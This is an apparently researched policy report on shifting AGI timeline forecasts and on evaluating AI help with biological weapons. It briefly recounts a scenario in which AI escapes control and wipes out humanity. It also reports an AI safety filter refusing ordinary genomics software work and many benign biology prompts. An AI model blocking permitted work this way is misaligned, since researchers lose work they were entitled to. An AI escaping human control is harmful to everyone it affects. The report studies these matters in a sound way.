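GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, which the division organises, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. The council had no formal charter, and GAO recommended that the Pentagon give it one and set how often it meets. The steering committee's meeting schedule is set by law, which should make a similar lapse less likely.

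These figures cover one small division, and the Pentagon finds people for AI work that its leaders consider urgent. Stanley told Congress that by May the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. The shortage therefore seems to reflect priorities more than a general lack of money or talent. The deputy secretary could fix the committee's shortage by assigning it perhaps a dozen full-time analysts. Harrigan's amendment would make such a choice easier to check by requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress each year how many posts for AGI work it had authorised and how many it had filled.

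## AI 2027 and its quarterly revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, released the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a well-known example of the AGI forecasts that the Pentagon's steering committee has to analyse. In the scenario, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and far surpasses humans by the end of 2027. The group has since published four revisions of the forecasts behind it. The first delayed the main date by about two years, and the next three moved it earlier by at least as much.

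### A story set in 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could have mistaken it for a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and he left in 2024. His co-authors on AI 2027 include Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting programme at RAND.

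The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. During 2026 its systems automate much of its coding, while China's government merges the country's AI projects to catch up. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AI outperforms its best programmers. Each generation then helps to build the next one faster, and superintelligence arrives within the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company races on and loses control of its AI, which wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and keeps control.

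When the authors began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, meaning he gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then. His median had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but they kept the story in 2027 because rewriting it would have taken a lot of time and changed little of substance. By then 2027 was only his mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in each of the next two years, and 50 per cent later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that when the group published its first revision, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported a much larger delay than the authors had announced. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's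 median for a "superhuman coder" was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

### December 2025: a corrected model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released on 31 December 2025, introduced a milestone called the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Automated Coder milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder milestone, which also required AI to be much faster than the best human programmers and to run in many copies.

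The forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder used a measurement by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR gives models coding tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, such as 80 per cent. The forecast extrapolated the growth of this horizon to the length judged necessary for an Automated Coder, allowing for changes in the supply of computing power and for the help that AI gives to AI research.

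Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032. Most of the delay came from the new method. With Lifland's parameters, the date for the older milestone, the superhuman coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of these five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could replace programmers. The old model had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a programming error. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Revised parameters added the last year. Only 0.6 of a year, about an eighth of the total change, came from new data, which showed time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

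The range around these medians was very wide. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after 2085. A 10 per cent chance of arrival within 18 months is enough to justify a cheap hedging action, even though his median was six years away.

### April 2026: faster models

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved Lifland's from early 2032 (slightly earlier than the date he had announced in December) to mid-2030. The method stayed much the same this time, but METR had released a new version of its measurements and tested several new models, and both showed rapid growth. In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

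Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement that no measurement could settle. He did so because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of his total change.

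The authors also cited the commercial success of coding agents. Anthropic's coding tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. These sales were evidence that the tools were useful outside tests, though they did not directly measure how close the tools were to replacing engineers.

### August 2026: extrapolating coding uplift

By then the authors trusted time horizons less. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether each doubling would come faster than the last. If the horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, after which AI could do coding tasks of any length. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon keeps growing but never becomes infinite. In December, Kokotajlo had calculated that assuming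 steady instead of accelerating growth would move his forecast for an Automated Coder back five years, to 2034.

On 16 August the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors trust most, extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI does not speed engineers up at all, so the authors track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

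Months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Here U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which a lab would have an Automated Coder, and D is the number of months U − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5. U − 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

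The evidence for these numbers is thin. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026. The doubling time comes mainly from such surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would mean doubling every two months, but the forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model. The surveys are also hard to compare, since the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

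With U* fixed at 20, the formula gives these results in months:

| Doubling time | Uplift now 1.2 | Uplift now 2 | Uplift now 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 months | 33 | 21 | 13 |
| 8 months | 53 | 34 | 21 |

The dates run from May 2027 to January 2031. The doubling time matters most, because a 20 per cent error in it changes the answer by 20 per cent. If today's uplift above 1 is only half as large as Kokotajlo thinks, the answer grows by one doubling time, or five months. A ministry with a small research budget would therefore gain more from repeating the same careful uplift study every six months than from one very precise study.

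A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up does not show that a company could do without its programmers. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of the work almost instantly and people do the remaining 5 per cent at their old pace. The work goes 20 times as fast, yet without the people it would never be finished. In the authors' full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do eventually passes 100 per cent, so people become unnecessary, usually at an uplift of about 32. But this follows from the shape of the curve they chose. If a lab dismissed its programmers only once AI did 99 per cent of the work, U* would be 100 and Kokotajlo's 21 months would become 33.

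The revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own parameters. Overall, their medians moved only slightly earlier.

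From August, the forecasters also made all their dates conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for political or voluntary slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. If a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 50 per cent chance by mid-2028 on the new condition, and sees a 20 per cent chance that governments or companies will delay it beyond then, the overall chance is 40 per cent. Because the earlier dates mixed the two kinds of forecast, any small difference between them and later dates may come partly from the new definition. A ministry has to factor in its own estimate of the chance of a slowdown before it uses the dates in a budget.

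### November 2026: back to 2027

The next revision came less than three months later. On 5 November METR released the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, for which it examined internal data and interviewed staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR used a combined score from many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers. Since October 2025 the score of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. METR's 95 per cent interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

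METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration. The acceleration added 0.9 to a baseline speed of 1, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

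All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. The term means, roughly, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In the project's model, such a system must also be able to do all of a lab's coding, so the new forecast implies that the Automated Coder will also arrive by the end of 2027.

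| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New method and corrected errors |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data, and a lower requirement from Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed | New methods that agreed with the old one |
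| November 2026 (implied) | By end of 2027 | By end of 2027 | METR's estimate for one company |

The latest change rests on new data that outsiders can only partly check. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. The share due to AI is an acknowledged guess. If progress had really sped up by a factor of 1.5 and AI caused half of the increase, AI would be adding only 25 per cent to the pace. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They acknowledge that their modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. It would be worthwhile for governments to ask METR and Anthropic for the missing evidence.

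The table also shows that a better model gave little protection against a wrong forecast. In December 2025 the authors corrected real errors, but the corrections moved their medians further from the date they now expect. Anyone who postponed an 18-month training programme because of the December medians, then started it after the November 2026 update, would finish in May 2028.

### How the scenario has fared

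The authors have also compared AI 2027 with events. For each number in the scenario, they estimate a pace, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and reached $500 billion by October, so growth that the authors had expected to take two months took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

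The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts overall progress at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027. Scores on a standard test of software repairs rose from 72 to 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, instead of the predicted 85. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The leading American company was perhaps two months ahead of its rivals at most, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

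By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had put the pace at about 75 per cent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90. Some of this rise may come from a change in the grading, because the authors had dropped the oldest predictions by August, including the one about software repairs. The result also depends on how they average. In February, averaging all the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the mean from about 65 per cent to 75.

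The authors also use the pace as a forecast. AI 2027 has the Automated Coder arriving at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace it would arrive after 28 months, in August 2027, and at 60 per cent after 35 months, in early 2028. But this assumes that events keep following the scenario's path at a constant speed, whereas the scenario has progress accelerating sharply in 2027. The grades so far cover only the earlier, more ordinary part of the scenario.

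Two of the clearest misses in AI 2027 concern politics. In the scenario, China's leaders have merged the country's AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026 and made computing power a high priority. The authors concede that this seems not to have happened. AI 2027 was close on the technical gap, however. It predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, and a later analysis put the gap at about seven. The largest numerical error was in public salience, measured by the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, which has hardly risen. The authors suspect they picked a poor measure, because AI seems to them much more prominent than a year ago, but people who work on AI are badly placed to judge that.

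### Too many parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR has made the most useful technical criticism of the December model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he counts 33 parameters and finds that one, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A model with so many parameters can also fit past data well and still predict badly.

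Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters in about 15 hours. He leaves out time horizons and assumes that people remain the bottleneck on every task that AI cannot yet do. If AI can do a share f of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, and research labour becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as productive. He estimates f at 25 to 50 per cent in January 2026, which multiplies productivity by 1.33 to 2. Better AI raises f, which speeds up research, which improves AI further. In this model f approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, so he forecasts when it will pass 99 per cent, with a median of 2032.

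That was several years later than Kokotajlo's date, but Kwa had chosen cautious assumptions. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it down. His criticism undermines the precision of the group's dates much more than the claim that AI might automate its own development soon. He had also suggested that direct estimates of uplift would narrow the range better than time horizons, and in August the group made these estimates its main method.

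Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier years, but AI did so little of the research before 2025 that the main effect he was modelling barely existed. For the same reason, a good fit to the past would not show that either his model or theirs can predict an acceleration.

### AI as normal technology

Other critics, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accept that AI will keep improving but doubt that this will transform the world quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as AI 2027, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged whole buildings around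 them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too. They also think people can keep control of AI, and they recommend policies that make society more resilient however AI develops.

The feedback loop in AI 2027 runs inside a single company, which can use AI in its own research whether or not hospitals or ministries adopt it. AI labs also adopt their own products faster than anyone else. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun. But METR measured progress mostly on tests with clear goals and checkable answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that such tests exaggerate how useful AI is in messy real-world work.

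The economic evidence partly supports each side. AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than most people forecast, which is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption. But *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that there were still no large effects on total output or employment in October 2026. Surveyed forecasters had expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The true figure was higher, at 5.7 per cent, but still a small share.

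A defence ministry has to take both possibilities seriously because both could be true. Labs might reach an Automated Coder in 2027 while the ministry still needs years to approve, buy and learn to use the resulting systems. The danger would then come from a rival or criminal group that adopted them sooner.

### What other forecasters expected

AI 2027 has done well by the standards of AI forecasting. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic,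 and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18.

Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It forecast that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts, but his figure of 70 to 90 per cent for its overall pace comes from the authors' own grading, so he has not confirmed it independently.

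The largest misjudgement Todd found was in mathematics. At the end of 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that many were early in their careers and that half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

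| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

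The forecasters were fairly close on most of the tests but much less accurate on revenue and public concern. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this may be because people can agree about future test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades, differ in this way. A good record of predicting test scores therefore gives a planner little help in choosing between their views.

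Forecasters have also struggled to predict how governments and competitors respond. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay from 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, with the rest still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall behind and fade away. The essay's strategic advice relied on that prediction, because an American lead is worth less if anyone can download a model nearly as good.

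## Planning for biological capability: tests, forecasts and thresholds

The invented ministry's plan assumed that AI gives untrained people no significant help in laboratory biology. The evidence conflicts. By 2025 leading AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In February 2026 the largest public trial found that AI had not significantly helped beginners in a real laboratory. Seven months later Anthropic judged that its most capable model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Developers and governments had to decide on safeguards and budgets before anyone could reconcile these findings.

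### From written tests to yearly risk

Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to gather. Evaluators put questions to an AI model, compare its answers with those of specialists, and can repeat the test whenever a developer releases a new model. But a model's correct answer does not show that a beginner would have asked the question, noticed a wrong answer or managed the work by hand. Researchers can narrow this gap by testing people as they use AI, rather than testing the AI alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and often brought their scores close to or above those of experts. These tasks did not test whether beginners could do laboratory work.

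In expert red-teaming, specialists use a model as a capable adversary might and judge how much it helped. They can find abilities that test writers didn't think to look for, but they may misjudge how much a beginner does not know. A controlled trial, in which volunteers are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, relies less on opinion but takes months.

Planners need forecasts or risk models to estimate the chance of an attack from any of these results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds a simple model from historical cases and expert estimates. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to do the necessary laboratory work by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. The report equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected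 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). The estimate of expected deaths therefore depends heavily on how bad an epidemic would be, which no test of AI can measure.

### An ability that arrived early

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had gained certain abilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, or about one every 67 years, given several hypothetical AI abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

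Most participants did not expect AI to surpass people on that test until after 2030, but when researchers gave the test to AI models, they found that AI already had. A government that had planned around the expected date would have scheduled its response for the next decade, whereas one that had agreed to act when AI surpassed people on the test would have had to act at once.

It is less clear that anyone should have raised the risk estimate to 1.5 per cent. When the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters on a similar question, their median was still 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and a different group answered it. Perhaps many of the later forecasters did not know that AI had passed the test. Or perhaps an ability seems more dangerous when people imagine it than when they can see its limits.

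These estimates are also very hard to check. The middle half of the 77 forecasters' estimates ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Like a year of peace under the Ten Year Rule, a quiet 2028 would be almost no help in choosing between them.

### The trial of 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the ministry's assumption. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers gave them four hours' training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet and 76 with the internet alone.

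The volunteers spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five harmless tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that stood in for work with viruses. They worked alone, and nobody told them how to do the tasks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, so the trial measured how much the unfiltered models could help a beginner. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

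The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The secondary outcomes were success rates on individual tasks. None differed significantly between the full groups, though the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was on one core task, which 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the other group completed. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among volunteers who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80 per cent against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant.

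Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most natural reading is that AI helped people modestly to start and make progress, but that this help seldom led to a finished result.

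AI may have helped much more with on-screen tasks than with laboratory work for several reasons. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong technical details on one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Some volunteers also made little use of the tools they had, and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier users did no better than lighter users on the one task where the researchers could compare them. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, and the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

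Specialists had expected more too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe what the 77 forecasters predicted before they saw the results:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
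| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Participants in the 2025 study had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but this time forecasters overestimated how much beginners could do with it. A planner therefore can't correct expert opinion by moving every estimate in the same direction.

### What a null result leaves open

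The trial turned out to be too small to answer its main question reliably. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

A test at the usual 5 per cent level comes out non-significant 95 per cent of the time if AI has no effect, and 64 per cent of the time if AI doubles the odds of success. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should favour no effect by about three to two (0.95 ÷ 0.64). The actual counts favour no effect somewhat more strongly, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Overall, the result is strong evidence against a very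 large effect but only weak evidence against a doubling.

The result also reflects the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 was the newest major model the volunteers could use for more than a few days, and they had it for only the last two weeks. By December 2026 most of the models in the trial were at least a year and a half old, and people had had that much longer to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not suitably estimate the worst-case risk from leading models. But they supplied the materials and a working laboratory, which someone attempting real misuse would have to obtain without attracting attention.

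Forecasters gave the trial modest weight. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030, though forecasters had been badly wrong about the first trial.

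They also said how other results would change their estimates of the yearly risk. If 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the others completed the core tasks, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. If half the AI group succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 per cent. These answers are more useful to a planner than the predicted dates, because officials can turn them into triggers.

### Acting without proof

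In May 2025, nine months before anyone could read the trial's results, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these safeguards, which make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. Earlier that year, the company had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but thought that a model in the near future might. It had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic explained that its policy allowed it to release a model under "a higher standard than we are sure is needed".

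This reversed the burden of proof. A developer can add safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless tests show that the model is safe. These rules lead to opposite decisions only when the tests are inconclusive. If Anthropic had had the results of the novice trial in May 2025, the first rule would not have required the safeguards, because the trial did not show that AI helped. The second would have required them, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

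The second rule makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the safeguards cost users $1 billion a year in lost work, and would prevent $10 billion a year in expected harm if the model did give significant help. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance of the model giving such help is above 10 per cent. Few tests in biology could show that the chance is lower than that. Acting early also allowed Anthropic to develop and test its protections before it needed them, which matters for anything with a long lead time.

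OpenAI made the same kind of decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" biological capability. It did so although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it gives someone with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

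That fixed date is a sensible precaution. If evaluators compared each new model with everything already available, including last year's AI, every model might look like a small step and none would ever cross the threshold. But OpenAI publishes less of the evidence behind its judgements than Anthropic does. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Mowshowitz called that model's system card (the report that accompanies a release) stingy compared with Anthropic's.

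### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser ones and is open only to vetted users.

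| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | New weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Judged to be reached | Not reached, with "some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Already reached by Mythos 5.1 | Not reached |

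Treating a model as having CB-1 capability is a decision about safeguards, which a developer may make out of caution without judging that the model has the capability. In June Anthropic only treated Mythos 5 as having it and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model for weapons. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did have the capability. Three weeks later the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 went back to "treat", although it found only modest differences between the two models. The variation may just be loose drafting, but a ministry should not record "treated as CB-1" as if it were a test result.

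Anthropic tests for CB-2 partly by giving people a research problem and a model to help them work on it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

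The low feasibility scores are the best reason to accept Anthropic's conclusion, as Mowshowitz does. The time savings are weaker evidence in either direction, because the 15-day figure is an estimate and the novice trial showed how unreliable people's beliefs about AI's usefulness can be.

Mowshowitz also asks what higher score would have counted as crossing the threshold, and doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. CB-2 is not yet a trigger, because no score has been fixed in advance. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended on tests that need a great deal of human labour. Anthropic released major models every few weeks that autumn, and such tests are hard to repeat that often.

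The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to concern help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version looks harder to meet, and a model that falls short of it could still be quite dangerous. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and still placed it below CB-2.

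### The price of caution

Researchers bear much of the burden of these safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and routed them to a less capable model. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to plan a rewrite of a genomics program in another programming language. He had done similar work with earlier Claude models without much trouble. Fable's filter immediately rejected the request on safety grounds, although the request was for software work.

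In August the company retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent, but that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Independent tests suggest that problems with ordinary questions continued after this. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, regularly puts 542 prompts to models from ten developers and records how many hazardous ones they refuse and how many benign ones they answer. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the benign prompts in October and 57 per cent in early November.

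A critic can add that the evidence of danger is thin. The best trial found no significant benefit, experts overestimated how much AI would help beginners, and the developer sets and grades its own tests. Blocking Fable also doesn't stop anyone from using another company's model, and it certainly harms medical research, though nobody has measured how much.

Anthropic replies that harmful and beneficial work in biology often look alike, that skilled attackers know how to exploit this, and that misuse could be catastrophic. It also argues that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter. The strongest part of this case is that the company could undo much of its mistake, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. It had corrected most of the unnecessary blocking within two months. This difference justifies a broad filter at launch but not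 leaving one in place, and a developer that relies on the argument should publish how often it blocks legitimate work and when it intends to stop.

Vetted access reduces the downside further. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply for the version with looser safeguards. But vetting has to catch trained people with bad intentions, whom an assumption about untrained people does not cover. There is some reason to worry about them. In September, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

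### Rewriting the assumption

The ministry's sentence, that AI gives untrained people no significant help, no longer fits the evidence. It also fails to separate what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. In December 2026 a planner could defensibly write this instead:

*The most capable models, without their safeguards, may significantly help people with a basic technical background. Until April 2027 this plan relies on those safeguards, and on the difficulty of laboratory work, to keep such people from succeeding. It does not assume that either will stop trained scientists or states.*

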